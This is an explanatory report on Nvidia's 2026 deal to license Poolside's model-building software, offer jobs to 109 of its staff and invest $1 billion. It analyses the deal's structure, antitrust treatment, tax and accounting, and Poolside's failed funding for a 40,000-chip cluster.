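# Nvidia's 2026 deal with Poolside: a $6 billion license, 109 job offers and no acquisition

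## The two companies and the ways to take over a startup

In August 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to pay a reported $6 billion for a license to the software that Poolside, an AI startup, used to build its models. Nvidia also offered jobs to 109 Poolside employees and agreed to invest $1 billion in the company, which stays independent under its founders. Poolside told its investors that the deal was neither an acquisition nor an acquihire, which is the purchase of a company mainly to hire its staff.

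The deal's terms come from a letter written by Poolside. Newcomer, a newsletter about venture capital, first reported on the letter, and the technology news site TNW described its contents in *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory* (2026). When the TNW article appeared on August 21, Poolside had not published the letter and Nvidia had not commented publicly. The deal included 109 job offers, so at most 109 people moved under it.

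### Nvidia

Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that originally drew the images in video games. Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a GPU does thousands of those multiplications at once where an ordinary processor does a few. Nvidia also sells the networking equipment that connects thousands of GPUs into a cluster. Since 2007, developers have written much of their AI software on CUDA, a programming platform that Nvidia built for its own chips. Google and a few other large companies design their own AI chips. A startup can rent some of those, but it may have to rewrite a lot of code to use them.

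NVIDIA took in $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, about 93% of it from data centers. The Poolside license fee equals less than five days of revenue at that rate. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress presented the results as interim chief executive because the founder, Jensen Huang, had stepped down.

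Nvidia also invests in the companies that buy its chips. Heeter, Clark and Palazzolo reported in *Nvidia Accelerates AI Startup Investments, Nears Deal With Cloud Provider Lambda Labs* that Nvidia had a "stranglehold" over the market for data center chips and that within a few months it had become one of the biggest venture investors in an important class of its own customers. Poolside trained its models on Nvidia chips, and Nvidia owned shares in Poolside well before August 2026. Nvidia also trains its own family of models, Nemotron, so it was already Poolside's supplier, part-owner and competitor when they made the deal.

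### Poolside

Poolside grew out of a failed acquisition. In 2017 Jason Warner, then chief technology officer of GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, tried to buy source{d}, a startup in which Eiso Kant was applying neural networks to programming. Kant declined, but the two became friends. According to Dayan's company profile *Poolside* (2025), written for the research arm of the investment firm Contrary, they spent the next six years working out what an AI toolset for developers should look like. During that time Warner oversaw the launch of GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, and then worked as a venture capitalist, while Kant ran a company that analyzed how engineering teams work. They founded Poolside in 2023.

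Kant and Warner run Poolside as co-CEOs, though published accounts differ on their titles. Kant and Warner (2026) both signed *Introducing Laguna XS.2 and Laguna M.1* as co-CEO in April 2026, and the conference organizer AI Engineer still listed them that way in its company profile *Poolside* (2026), which it checked a week after news of the deal broke. Dayan listed Warner as chief executive and Kant as chief technology officer in May 2025, and TNW called Kant "chief executive" in its report on the deal. AI Engineer's profile *Eiso Kant* explains the older titles, since Kant started as chief technology officer and later joined Warner as chief executive.

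The third founder, in a slightly looser sense, is Margarida Garcia, who runs operations and previously worked at source{d}. A speaker biography, MIT Technology Review's *Margarida Garcia*, describes her as a "founding team member" and vice president of operations, and Poolside has called her its chief operating officer in a job advertisement. Accounts of the founding usually name only Warner and Kant.

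Sources also differ on where Poolside is based. Berthelot and Ghosh (2024), in *AI startup Poolside nears $3 billion valuation before ever releasing product*, called it Paris-based and reported that it had moved to France in 2023. In its press release for the model Laguna S 2.1, Poolside (2026) gave San Francisco as its headquarters.

Poolside built coding models for customers that do not let their code leave their own systems. Ordinary AI coding assistants send a programmer's code to the vendor's servers, which banks, government agencies and defense contractors often forbid. Poolside instead installed its models inside the customer's systems, where it could also tune them on the customer's code and documents. Dayan reported that, as of May 2025, Poolside sold two models this way, one for longer tasks through a chat window and one that completed code as the programmer typed. Neither was available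 to the public. The customers were large companies and government agencies that Poolside did not name, and some complained that its team was too small to give them enough support after the sale.

Poolside released models to the public for the first time in April 2026, under the name Laguna, and followed them with Laguna S 2.1 in July. The deal with Nvidia came a month later.

### What it takes to build a model

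A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, with rules for combining them. Laguna S 2.1 has 118 billion parameters. At the start of training the numbers are random. The training software gives the model a stretch of text or code, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After enough repetitions the predictions become good.

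A coding model then goes through a second stage of training, by trial and error. Poolside's method, which the company calls reinforcement learning from code execution feedback, gives the model a realistic task from an existing body of code. The model writes an attempt, and a computer compiles and tests it. Attempts that work earn a reward, and the software adjusts the parameters to make similar attempts more likely. Dayan said Poolside had more than 500,000 open-source code collections to draw tasks from. Because this process produces new training data, Poolside could improve its models without relying on its customers' private code.

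All this requires data, chips, engineers and software. Poolside reported that Laguna S 2.1 used 4,000 Nvidia H200 GPUs for just under four weeks. Kant and Warner credited the April models to a group of about 60 people, and in July Kant said on a podcast that engineering and research together had fewer than 115. The software has to clean and mix the data, keep thousands of chips busy when some of them fail, run experiments on small models before the developer risks money on a large one, and compare the results. Nvidia licensed the Model Factory, the system Poolside had built to prepare data and to train, test and compare models.

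Training a model produces a file of parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the files for their strongest models on servers they control and charge for access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, and anyone can download, run and adjust it. Laguna XS.2, the small model Poolside released in April, runs on a single GPU, and its license lets people use it with few restrictions. This appealed to Poolside's customers because running a model on their own hardware keeps their code in-house.

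Laguna's open weights include the finished parameters but not the training data or the Model Factory. Nvidia could have downloaded the weights for free, like anyone else, but it paid for the means to make more such models.

### Four ways to obtain a startup's work

A large company can get what a startup has made in several ways, which differ in who owns the startup afterward, who receives the money and whether the government learns of the deal beforehand. In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires the parties to a large acquisition to report it to the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice and then wait, usually 30 days, before closing. This requirement, called premerger notification, gives the two agencies time to ask questions, and to sue if they think the deal would harm competition, while the companies are still separate.

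**Buying the company.** The buyer purchases the shares and gets everything that comes with them, including the debts, lawsuits and employment contracts. The founders, investors and employees who hold stock get the money. Microsoft bought GitHub this way in 2018 for $7.5 billion. A purchase of that size normally requires notification, while a small one may fall below the act's dollar threshold. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Nvidia had taken over Kumo AI, a startup with $37 million in venture funding that made predictive models for companies such as DoorDash, and that Kumo's three founders had moved to Nvidia. Fortune could not learn the price, so outsiders cannot tell whether the deal was large enough to require notification.

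**Buying the assets.** The buyer purchases what the startup owns, such as its code, patents, equipment and customer contracts, rather than its shares. The old shareholders still own the startup, though it may have little left but cash. The buyer pays the company, which has to pay its creditors before it distributes anything to investors. Buyers often prefer this form because most of the old debts and legal claims stay with the seller. The employees generally stay too, unless the buyer hires them separately. Much as with a share purchase, a large enough purchase of assets requires a notification filing.

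An **acquihire** is defined more by the buyer's motive than by its legal form. The buyer purchases the company, or sometimes its assets, because it wants the team, and it commonly shuts down the product and gives the engineers other work. Investors may recover only part of what they put in, since much of the buyer's spending goes to the employees as salary and stock that they earn by staying. The usual notification rules apply, but many acquihires are too small to require notification. An acquihire can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary purchase. For example, when Poolside bought the startup Fern Labs in 2025, it gained both a product for coordinating several AI agents and, as AI Engineer noted, engineers who work directly with customers.

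**The license-and-hire deal.** The buyer pays the startup for a license to its technology and hires its key staff under new contracts, without buying the company or its assets. The startup carries on as a separate company with the same shareholders, sometimes joined by the buyer as a minority investor. The license is usually non-exclusive, so the startup can keep using the technology and license it to others. An exclusive license would shut everyone else out and be much closer to a sale. The startup can pass the fee on to its investors. Poolside intends to distribute the $6 billion to its investors by the end of 2027, according to TNW, so they stand to collect a buyout-sized payment and keep their shares.

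A non-exclusive license or a job offer doesn't ordinarily count as an acquisition under the act, so regulators normally get no advance notice of either. An accompanying share purchase, like Nvidia's $1 billion stake, can require a filing by itself. Critics call the whole arrangement a reverse acquihire. Senator Warren's office (2026), writing about Nvidia's earlier deal with the chip startup Groq, defined the practice as "acquiring control of a company's key assets without acquiring the company itself" and raised the concern that buyers design such deals to avoid notification. The office also noted that both agencies can still review these deals under antitrust law. Any such review would come late, though, perhaps after the engineers had changed employers, and it is hard to imagine an order sending them back to their old jobs.

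By these definitions, Poolside described its deal correctly, because an acquihire is a kind of purchase and Nvidia did not buy the company. The critics object to the deal's substance, which depends mainly on what Poolside can still do afterward. Poolside kept the Model Factory and may license it to Nvidia's competitors. But the 109 offers come close to the total that Kant gave for his whole engineering and research staff a month earlier, and if most of those people accepted, Poolside would have few people left who know how to run the system. Poolside's founders are staying and the offers went to employees, whereas in the Groq deal the top engineers went to Nvidia and Groq appointed new management. Because of this reversal, the AI newsletter and podcast Latent Space called the Poolside deal a "reverse-execuhire".

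## What Nvidia and Poolside agreed in August 2026

Neither company announced the deal, and most of the published figures come from Poolside's letter to its investors, so it helps to know which reporters had read the letter and which were repeating another reporter's story.

### Who reported the terms

Newcomer published its story on August 20, 2026, according to the news site Forkast. The Information followed with a report that cited Newcomer, as PYMNTS noted in *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software*. The Wall Street Journal reviewed the letter, according to Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn’t Buy* (2026). Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the deal, and 杨 relayed its account in Chinese in *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权，另投10亿美元并吸纳百余名员工*.

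Forkast wrote that Bloomberg and The Information had confirmed Newcomer's story. That seems too strong for The Information, whose report cited Newcomer and so did not add a second source. Bloomberg's sources are better evidence, because they gave the same sums and added details about the valuation, but they may have been investors who had the letter. The letter is probably reliable on the amounts, because Poolside would risk a lawsuit if it misled its own shareholders about a $6 billion payment. It is weaker evidence of what kind of deal this was, because Poolside had an interest in describing it a particular way.

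Neither company immediately replied to PYMNTS's request for comment. In December 2025, an Nvidia spokesperson told PYMNTS that Nvidia had taken a non-exclusive license from Groq and hired engineers. The August reports contain no such statement from Nvidia about Poolside, and the contract is not public.

### The terms

**The license.** 杨, following Bloomberg, described the $6 billion as a fee for Poolside's AI models. According to the letter, Nvidia is paying for a non-exclusive license to the Model Factory, which makes more sense because the Laguna models are free to download. A non-exclusive license can still carry conditions, such as a ban on licensing to a named competitor or a right for Nvidia to get later versions. The reports do not cover such conditions or how long the license lasts.

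Nvidia has not explained the price. TNW quoted Amir Efrati of The Information, who wrote that it was unclear why Nvidia was paying so much.

PYMNTS reported that the 109 employees due to receive job offers had worked on Laguna, and Gear Live reported that they would work on Nemotron at Nvidia. Kant told the Latent Space podcast in July that fewer than 70 people had built Poolside's latest model, so the offers must have gone to many people outside that team.

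Several outlets reported the offers as hires. Forkast described the 109 employees as "transferring" to Nvidia, and Le Fil IA's *Hardware + Software* (2026), a machine-made French summary of another site's article, described Nvidia as absorbing 109 engineers by August 25. The letter, as TNW and PYMNTS reported it, mentions only offers. The number who accepted is not established, and engineers who had just trained a competitive model would have had other choices.

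Nvidia agreed to invest $1 billion in Poolside in exchange for new shares, at a pre-money valuation of $12 billion. This money goes to Poolside itself, whereas the license fee is meant to pass through Poolside to its shareholders. According to Bloomberg's sources, as relayed by 杨, the license and the investment are separate arrangements, and the $12 billion valuation excludes the license fee.

All three founders are staying with Poolside, according to TNW and PYMNTS. Gear Live names only Kant and Warner, and the third is presumably Garcia. The reports do not give the length of any commitment to stay.

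Reports differ on who will share the $6 billion that Poolside plans to distribute by the end of 2027. TNW said the money would go to investors, while Bloomberg's sources said it would go to existing shareholders. Shareholders are a wider group, because founders hold shares and so do most startup employees after a year or two. Some of the money may well go to people who never invested in the company.

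Poolside said the deal was "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire", but also announced a large-scale restructuring of its business, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA выплатит Poolside за лицензию $6 млрд* (2026), which drew on the Journal's report. Both can be true because a company can lose most of its engineers without changing owners.

### What the fee does and does not pay for

The fee works out to about $55 million per job offer, a figure useful for comparing this deal with others. Nvidia pays the $6 billion to Poolside, and whatever salary and stock it promised the 109 people is separate. The reports do not include those amounts or what happens to Poolside stock that the departing employees had not yet earned. Startup employees usually forfeit such stock when they leave, unless the company decides otherwise.

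Autobound (2026), a service that summarizes company news for salespeople, reported that the employees joining Nvidia would share about $6 billion and that the founders would receive about $1 billion. Those amounts match the license fee and the share purchase, but Autobound seems to have named the wrong recipients. Poolside's letter said that the $6 billion would go to investors. Employees who own Poolside shares may receive part of it, but as shareholders, and presumably whether or not they take jobs at Nvidia. Autobound also put the value of the deal at $12 billion, which is Poolside's pre-money valuation.

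Le Fil IA wrongly reported that the deal came 72 hours after Poolside failed to raise $2 billion. In the letter, Poolside placed that failure around the end of 2025, roughly eight months before the deal.

### What the new shares are worth

A pre-money valuation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares that exist before the investment. Suppose Poolside had 120 million shares. A pre-money valuation of $12 billion would make each one worth $100, and Nvidia's $1 billion would buy 10 million new ones. Those new shares would be 10 million of 130 million, or about 7.7% of a company valued at $13 billion.

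Nvidia's total stake is larger than the new shares alone because it already owned shares in Poolside. It took part in Poolside's $500 million round in October 2024, according to *Nvidia is reportedly investing up to $1 billion in Poolside*, a news report published a year later and based on Bloomberg's reporting. The size of that earlier holding is not public. If it had been 5%, the new shares would have diluted it to 4.6% and brought Nvidia's total to about 12.3%.

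It is less clear whether Nvidia bought more shares between those two dates. TNW wrote that Nvidia had "committed" up to $1 billion in October 2025, but the earlier report said only that Nvidia was looking to invest at least $500 million, and would go up to $1 billion only if Poolside raised the rest of a $2 billion round. Poolside did not close that round in time, so Nvidia probably never owed the second half of the money. It may or may not have paid the first half.

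The $12 billion valuation deserves some suspicion. Poolside was seeking the same valuation in the 2025 round, when it still had its whole engineering team and hoped to train much larger models. By August 2026 it was about to offer most of that team to Nvidia. Nvidia also set the prices of both the license and the shares, so it could have paid a little more for one and less for the other at the same total cost. A valuation that several competing investors had agreed on would be better evidence of what the remaining company is worth.

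The $12 billion valuation excludes the $6 billion license fee. If it had included the fee, the price would have valued the rest of Poolside at only $6 billion. According to Bloomberg's sources, the earlier shareholders have a claim on $6 billion in cash, before tax, and keep shares worth another $12 billion at Nvidia's price.

### What the investors get back

Poolside had raised far less than the $6 billion license fee. The wiki entry *Poolside AI* lists a $26 million seed round, a further $100 million, and $500 million in October 2024, for a total of $626 million. The fee is 9.6 times that amount. The multiple would be lower if Nvidia invested any of the money it discussed in 2025.

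| Capital counted | Total | Fee as a multiple, before tax | After 21% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds up to October 2024 | $626 million | 9.6 | 7.6 |
| The same, plus $500 million from Nvidia | $1.13 billion | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| The same, plus $1 billion from Nvidia | $1.63 billion | 3.7 | 2.9 |

These are averages, and the actual amounts vary widely. The investors of October 2024 put in $500 million at a valuation of $3 billion. If that valuation included their own money, they bought a sixth of the company. A sixth of $6 billion is $1 billion, so they would double their money before tax in about three years and still own their shares. Later stock issues would have reduced their stake somewhat. The seed investors paid much less per share and would do far better. Venture investors also tend to hold preferred shares, which can entitle them to be paid first, but Poolside's terms are private.

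Nvidia is a Poolside shareholder, so if the fee were distributed in proportion to ownership, Nvidia would get back $60 million for every 1% of Poolside it owned before the deal. It is unclear whether the newly issued shares would also receive part of the fee. If they did, Nvidia would get back roughly another $460 million, though a valuation that excludes the fee suggests that the fee belongs to the earlier shareholders.

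Poolside could owe a good deal of the money in tax. A license fee is income to the company that receives it, and the federal corporate tax rate is 21%. If the whole fee were taxable in the United States and Poolside had nothing to deduct, it would owe $1.26 billion and keep $4.74 billion. But Poolside has losses to deduct from years of spending on chips and salaries. If it had spent all of the $626 million and could deduct every dollar from the fee, it would save about $130 million and still owe more than $1.1 billion. Larger losses would reduce the bill further, state taxes would add to it, and the total would change if a subsidiary outside the United States owned part of the software.

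It is hard to see how Poolside could distribute a full $6 billion from a $6 billion fee. On the simplest assumptions, its tax bill would exceed the $1 billion that Nvidia is investing. The letter's figure may be the amount before tax, or Poolside may have larger deductions than its known fundraising suggests.

The shareholders may then owe tax on what they receive. If they had sold their shares to Nvidia for $6 billion, normally only they would have owed tax, not Poolside. On these assumptions, the license leaves them about $1 billion worse off than a sale at the same price. In exchange, they keep the company and avoid the wait and risk of a merger review.

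### What it costs Nvidia

Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion and net profit of $59.7 billion for the 13 weeks to July 26, 2026, the last full quarter before the deal. The figures come from its 10-Q, the quarterly report it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The license fee equals just under six days of that revenue, or about nine days of the profit. It also equals about 85% of the $7.1 billion Nvidia spent on research and development, including chip design, that quarter.

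The $1 billion for shares hardly registers. Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the first half of its fiscal year.

Most reports said that Nvidia had agreed to pay the $6 billion, but Gear Live wrote that it "paid" the money in August. Nvidia did not pay for its December 2025 license deal with Groq all at once. It still owed $3.9 billion on January 25, 2026, and $986 million on July 26. If Nvidia is paying Poolside in installments too, that would help explain why investors may have to wait until the end of 2027 for their money. The payment schedule is not public, however, and Poolside may instead want time to settle its taxes.

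### How Nvidia accounts for it

Nvidia filed its report for the July quarter on August 26, six days after Newcomer's story. The financial statements and notes do not mention Poolside. The deal came too late to affect that quarter's figures, but companies also use the notes to describe important events that happen after a quarter ends. Nvidia used them to disclose up to $105 billion in guarantees that it had given in August for data centers in Ohio. It may have judged the Poolside deal too small to need a note, since $6 billion is less than 2% of its total assets.

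Nvidia's treatment of its Groq agreement is the best available guide to how it might record the Poolside deal. In its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*, which covers the quarter of the Groq agreement, Nvidia listed "outlays for an intellectual property license" among its uses of cash. In the later 10-Q, it listed the unpaid part as "accrued purchase consideration", a phrase accountants ordinarily use for the price of an acquired business.

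The balance sheet supports this. Everything in Nvidia's line for patents and licensed technology had cost only $557 million as of July 26, so the Groq license, at a reported $20 billion, cannot be there. Most of it is probably in goodwill, which stood at $21.1 billion. Goodwill is the amount a buyer pays for a business beyond the value of its separately identifiable assets, such as patents and customer lists.

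Under US accounting rules, a company can acquire a "business" without buying any shares. Technology that comes with an organized group of people able to run it may qualify, because together they can produce something to sell. Nvidia could therefore record the Poolside deal as the acquisition of a business, while Poolside correctly tells its investors that nobody acquired the company. The accounting rules exist to show Nvidia's shareholders what it got for its money, and they do not decide how merger law classifies the deal.

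Nvidia did not charge the whole $6 billion fee as an expense in the next quarter, which ended on October 25. It reported that operating expenses rose from $8.4 billion to $9.2 billion, and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of its products, barely changed. Either Nvidia recorded the license as an asset, as it seems to have done with most of the Groq payment, or the deal had not closed by then. The notes on goodwill, intangible assets and accrued liabilities in its 10-Q for that quarter should show which, but it is not established how they record Poolside or whether they name it.

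### Poolside after the deal

Poolside's plans are vague. In their letter to shareholders about the restructuring, the founders wrote that they were "not ready to share the updated vision", which is unusual for such a letter.

According to TNW, the founders think open models will make human-level AI a commodity, while AI far beyond human ability will stay scarce and valuable. They also divided valuable problems into two kinds. Software and accounting are limited by intelligence, so they expect such work to become "a low margin commodity" as intelligence gets cheap. Curing cancer is limited by experiments, because even a very capable AI would have to test its ideas on real cells and patients. The founders expect most of the value to lie in this second kind of problem, and they predicted that AI would become the world's most valuable "scientific discovery engine".

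Poolside sold coding models, so this amounts to telling investors that its own market will stop being profitable. The view is also convenient for a company licensing its coding technology to Nvidia, though it may still be right. If Poolside acts on it, the company will need laboratories, or partners that have them, and different staff from those it had in July. The founders did not name a product, a partner or a date.

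Poolside had already spun out Poolside Infrastructure Company, which is building a 1.2-gigawatt data center in Texas, in January 2026. The spinoff appointed a chief executive about two months before the deal and a chief financial officer in the same week. TNW pointed out that both appointments came before the news broke, so they are poor evidence of a new strategy.

The August accounts of the letter cover the coding business least. Customers can keep running the models that Poolside installed on their systems, but they will need someone to fix faults and train replacement models. It is unclear who does that work now, or whether Poolside has released a model, licensed the Model Factory to anyone else or rebuilt its engineering team since August.

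## Why Poolside made the deal

In October 2025 Poolside was planning to train models with several trillion parameters on more than 40,000 new Nvidia chips. Ten months later it agreed to let Nvidia offer jobs to most of its engineers. In a letter to investors, Poolside blamed a funding round it could not finish in time. Other reporting supports much of that account but also suggests that investors doubted Poolside's models.

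### The early rounds

Redpoint Ventures, the venture capital firm where Warner was a managing director, led a $26 million seed round for Poolside in May 2023, according to Newcomer's *Former GitHub CTO Jason Warner Raises $26 Million* (2023). By August the total had reached $126 million. The American firm Felicis and the French billionaire Xavier Niel led the additional $100 million, according to Sifted's *US AI startup Poolside raises $126m seed round and relocates to France* (2023). Poolside had fewer than ten employees at the time. It needed the money early because it planned to train its own models, and it was already working with Scaleway, a French cloud provider, on the computing clusters for that training.

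Clark reported in *AI Startup Poolside Wants a $2 Billion Valuation* (2024) that the company was seeking roughly four times its previous valuation. That October, Poolside (2024) announced a $500 million round led by Bain Capital Ventures, and it confirmed to Sifted a higher valuation of $3 billion, including the new money (*'We have to build a very strong revenue engine'*, 2024). Nvidia joined at the final closing, as did the investment arms of Citi, Capital One and HSBC, banks of the kind Poolside hoped to sell to.

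The round allowed Poolside to bring 10,000 Nvidia GPUs online. The company had 62 employees and no public product. Garcia told Sifted that she did not expect investors to keep giving AI startups so much money for very long, and that Poolside would need real revenue to keep competing.

### The CoreWeave agreement and the Texas campus

CoreWeave is a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips. On October 15, 2025, CoreWeave (2025) announced that it would supply Poolside with a cluster of more than 40,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's newest chips. Poolside's founders expected the first chips to come online in December, according to the American Public Power Association.

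CoreWeave also planned to become Poolside's tenant, which would have made each company a large customer of the other. Poolside wanted to build a two-gigawatt data center campus in West Texas, called Project Horizon, in eight phases of 250 megawatts each. Data Center Frontier's *How CoreWeave and Poolside Are Teaming Up in West Texas* (2025) described a plan for CoreWeave to lease the first phase for 15 years, with an option on another 500 megawatts.

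Kant thought that buildings with power were scarcer than either chips or energy. TBPN Digest's summary of an interview, *Poolside's Eiso Kant on securing 40,000 GB300s from CoreWeave* (2025), reports his argument that a 250-megawatt data center now required a 15-year lease worth billions of dollars and a wait of 18 to 24 months. Only the largest cloud companies could manage that. Poolside wrote on its blog that a company had to control its infrastructure to control its future. It hoped to avoid the wait by generating its own electricity from gas and trucking in data halls built in sections at factories. Each two-megawatt hall would hold about 1,000 GPUs.

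Poolside tried to raise $2 billion to pay for its plans, at a pre-money valuation of $12 billion, four times its 2024 valuation. Bajwa (2025), in *Nvidia to invest up to $1 billion in AI startup Poolside*, relayed a Bloomberg report on October 30 that investors had already committed more than $1 billion, including about $700 million from existing shareholders. DIGITIMES reported that some of the money was for GB300 chips.

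Poolside may have been quite close to completing the round. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, listed Nvidia's $500 million to $1 billion separately from the $700 million. If Sacra is right and Nvidia had invested the full $1 billion, Poolside would have needed another $300 million.

### How Poolside lost the cluster

In the letter, Poolside wrote that at the end of 2025 it had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a 40,000-chip cluster due to come online in January. "We didn't close it in time, and we lost the cluster," TNW quoted the company as saying.

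The fundraising lasted longer than six weeks. Bloomberg reported on it in October, and on December 15 Globes' *Poolside AI targets Israel's defense sector* described the Nvidia-led round as still in progress. Globes gave the valuation as $14 billion, which is the same $12 billion plus the new money. The six weeks may have been the time CoreWeave allowed for payment.

The fullest independent account is the Financial Times' *Poolside hunts data centre partners after CoreWeave deal falls through*, published in early April 2026, more than four months before the Nvidia deal. Five people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Poolside could not bring the first cluster of chips online by CoreWeave's deadline, and that the two companies ended their contract. Four people said the $2 billion round had stalled and Poolside had struggled to convince investors it could train models as sophisticated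 as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. CoreWeave said both companies had chosen different paths for "their own strategic and timing reasons". Poolside and Nvidia declined to comment.

These accounts are compatible, since a company that cannot pay for chips cannot bring them online either. The Financial Times account is also consistent with a construction delay, if the chips were meant for the Texas campus. TBPN Digest's summary of the Kant interview connects the December chips to West Texas, while CoreWeave's announcement presented the cluster and the campus as separate projects. CoreWeave's version seems more likely, because Poolside had announced the campus only in October and could hardly have had it running by the end of the year.

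It is also possible that part of the round closed. Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists Poolside with $1.62 billion in total funding and a valuation of $13 billion after its latest round. However, adding Nvidia's $1 billion from August 2026 to the $626 million raised earlier and to the $12 billion valuation gives the same figures, so the listing is weak evidence that anyone paid in 2025.

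Poolside then split its model business from its infrastructure business, partly because the two appealed to different investors. It held talks with Google about 400 megawatts of capacity in Texas, but a person familiar with Google's position told the Financial Times that the talks were no longer active. In June the infrastructure company was still promoting Project Horizon to a skeptical public as a campus that would make its own power and recycle its cooling water, according to Hoodline's *Remote West Texas AI Fortress Swears It Won't Drain Fort Stockton Dry* (2026).

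### What the cluster would have cost

Neither company published the price of the cluster, but rental prices for similar chips give a rough idea. Running 40,000 chips for a year takes about 350 million chip-hours. CoreWeave's *Instance Pricing* quotes GB300s only on request, but lists four GB200s, the previous version, at $42 an hour, or $10.50 each. The venture investor Tunguz tracked a sharp rise in an index of market rents for the B200, a related chip, in the spring of 2026. Akash Network (2026), which has a commercial interest because it runs a marketplace for computing power, gave a median on-demand price for the B300, the graphics chip inside the GB300.

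| Chip and date | Source | Price per chip-hour | 40,000 chips for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, early March 2026 | Tunguz | $2.31 | $0.8 billion |
| B200, April 2026 | Tunguz | $4.95 | $1.7 billion |
| B300, August 2026 | Akash Network | $7.98 | $2.8 billion |
| GB200, list price | CoreWeave | $10.50 | $3.7 billion |

Poolside would probably have paid less than the last two prices, because large customers on long contracts get discounts and it made its agreement before rents rose. It would probably have paid more than the first price, because the GB300 is a better chip than the B200. A cost of $1 billion to $2 billion a year seems a reasonable guess.

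The $2 billion in the letter is also close to the price of the hardware. Akash Network cited a Morgan Stanley estimate of $3.99 million for a GB300 rack, which holds 72 chips. Poolside's cluster would have needed 556 racks, which would have cost about $2.2 billion before networking and buildings. SemiAnalysis (2026), a chip industry research firm, wrote that demand had become so strong that smaller cloud companies could get customers to prepay the whole cost of a cluster. If CoreWeave asked for something like that, the $2 billion would have covered more than one year's rent. This is a guess, though, and SemiAnalysis was describing the market in mid-2026, when chips were harder to get.

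Either way, Poolside could not have paid from its own funds. By then it had raised $626 million, not counting anything from the unfinished round. Kant valued the use of Poolside's 10,000 older H200 chips at $150 million to $200 million a year. If Poolside paid at about that rate from October 2024 to the end of 2025, it would have had roughly $400 million left before salaries. That would cover six months' rent on the new cluster at the lowest price in the table, or less than three months' at the April price.

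### Whether capital was the limit

Gear Live wrote that Poolside faced an obstacle "that had nothing to do with talent". This seems partly right. Poolside could not come close to affording the cluster, and Nvidia probably wouldn't have made 109 job offers to a team it thought was weak.

But investors decide whether to provide capital partly by judging the team. When Poolside asked for $2 billion, it had been working for two and a half years without releasing a model to the public, so outsiders had to judge it mostly by private demonstrations and the founders' reputations. The Financial Times reported that investors were not convinced. They may have been wrong about the engineers, and the later Laguna models are some evidence that they were. Even so, Poolside lacked money partly because it had failed to show what it could do.

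In its letter, Poolside told investors that it could have built a model to rival the best with 10,000 to 20,000 of the GB300s, at most half of the cluster. The commitments that Bloomberg reported in October came to more than half of the round, so it is unclear why Poolside did not take 20,000 chips. CoreWeave may have refused to divide the cluster, or the investors may have promised their money only if the whole round closed. Poolside could not easily have gone elsewhere, because GB300s were sold out through 2026, according to TBPN Digest. It is also easier to say in hindsight that half the chips would have been enough.

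By August 2026 the founders were arguing instead that next year's best models would need a cluster "far more than an order of magnitude larger", and that the constraint was "not only capital" but also data center space and computing contracts. Ten times the smallest cluster they mentioned would be 100,000 chips, which would cost about $7 billion a year at the August B300 price, more than Nvidia's entire license fee.

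The fee could still have rented 40,000 chips for about two years at that price. Poolside decided to distribute it to shareholders instead, which suggests that the founders no longer wanted to compete at that level even with the money to do so. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the fee came with Nvidia's job offers to the staff, so Poolside could not count on keeping its staff if it took the $6 billion.

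### Revenue, customers and competitors

No reliable figure for Poolside's revenue is public. Globes reported that it had signed contracts with the US Department of Defense and with large defense contractors such as Raytheon, whose parent company, RTX, became a customer through an Amazon platform in early 2025. In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment arm, was a shareholder. The size of Poolside's contracts is unknown, and a Department of Defense contract can be anything from a small pilot to a program worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Whatever its customers paid, Poolside still needed outside investors to pay for nearly all of the cluster.

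Poolside also competed in an expensive way. It had about 150 employees in December 2025, and it paid both to train its own models and to build the product around them. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, could offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without paying to train them, and those three companies could spread their training costs over many kinds of customers. Poolside's main advantage was that it could install everything inside a customer's own systems, which mattered most to a fairly narrow group of buyers.

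Two people told the Financial Times that Poolside saw an opening in the spring of 2026, when the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over the military use of its AI. Warner and Kant were betting that the market would be large enough for second-tier models to make money. They also hoped that a release at the end of April would revive their funding talks with Nvidia and venture firms. Poolside released its first Laguna models that month. The August letter was much gloomier about what they had been trying to fund in April, and predicted that software would become a low-margin business.

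Kant already held part of that view in October 2025, when he compared AI models to barrels of oil but still expected Poolside to earn its profits from the applications it built on top of the models.

### Nvidia's part in the outcome

Nvidia was Poolside's supplier and shareholder, and it was supposed to lead the funding round that failed. It also owned part of CoreWeave. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion More in CoreWeave, Offers New Chip* (2026), Nvidia bought another $2 billion of CoreWeave stock in January 2026, the month Poolside's cluster should have come online.

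Nvidia could have saved the round, since $2 billion is a small part of what it spends on shares in other companies. Its offer made the second $500 million depend on Poolside's other fundraising, so Nvidia would invest less if that fundraising failed, which is when Poolside would need the money most. However, investors often set such conditions to avoid being a company's only backer. It is not known whether Poolside asked Nvidia to drop the condition.

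No public evidence shows that Nvidia held back chips from Poolside or influenced CoreWeave's decision. Warren and Blumenthal, two US senators who wrote to Nvidia about its Groq deal, argued that Nvidia's hold on the chip market lets it control "which companies can compete in AI", but they were describing its power in general, not its treatment of Poolside. Nvidia also had little to gain from Poolside losing the cluster, since it could sell the chips to others either way.

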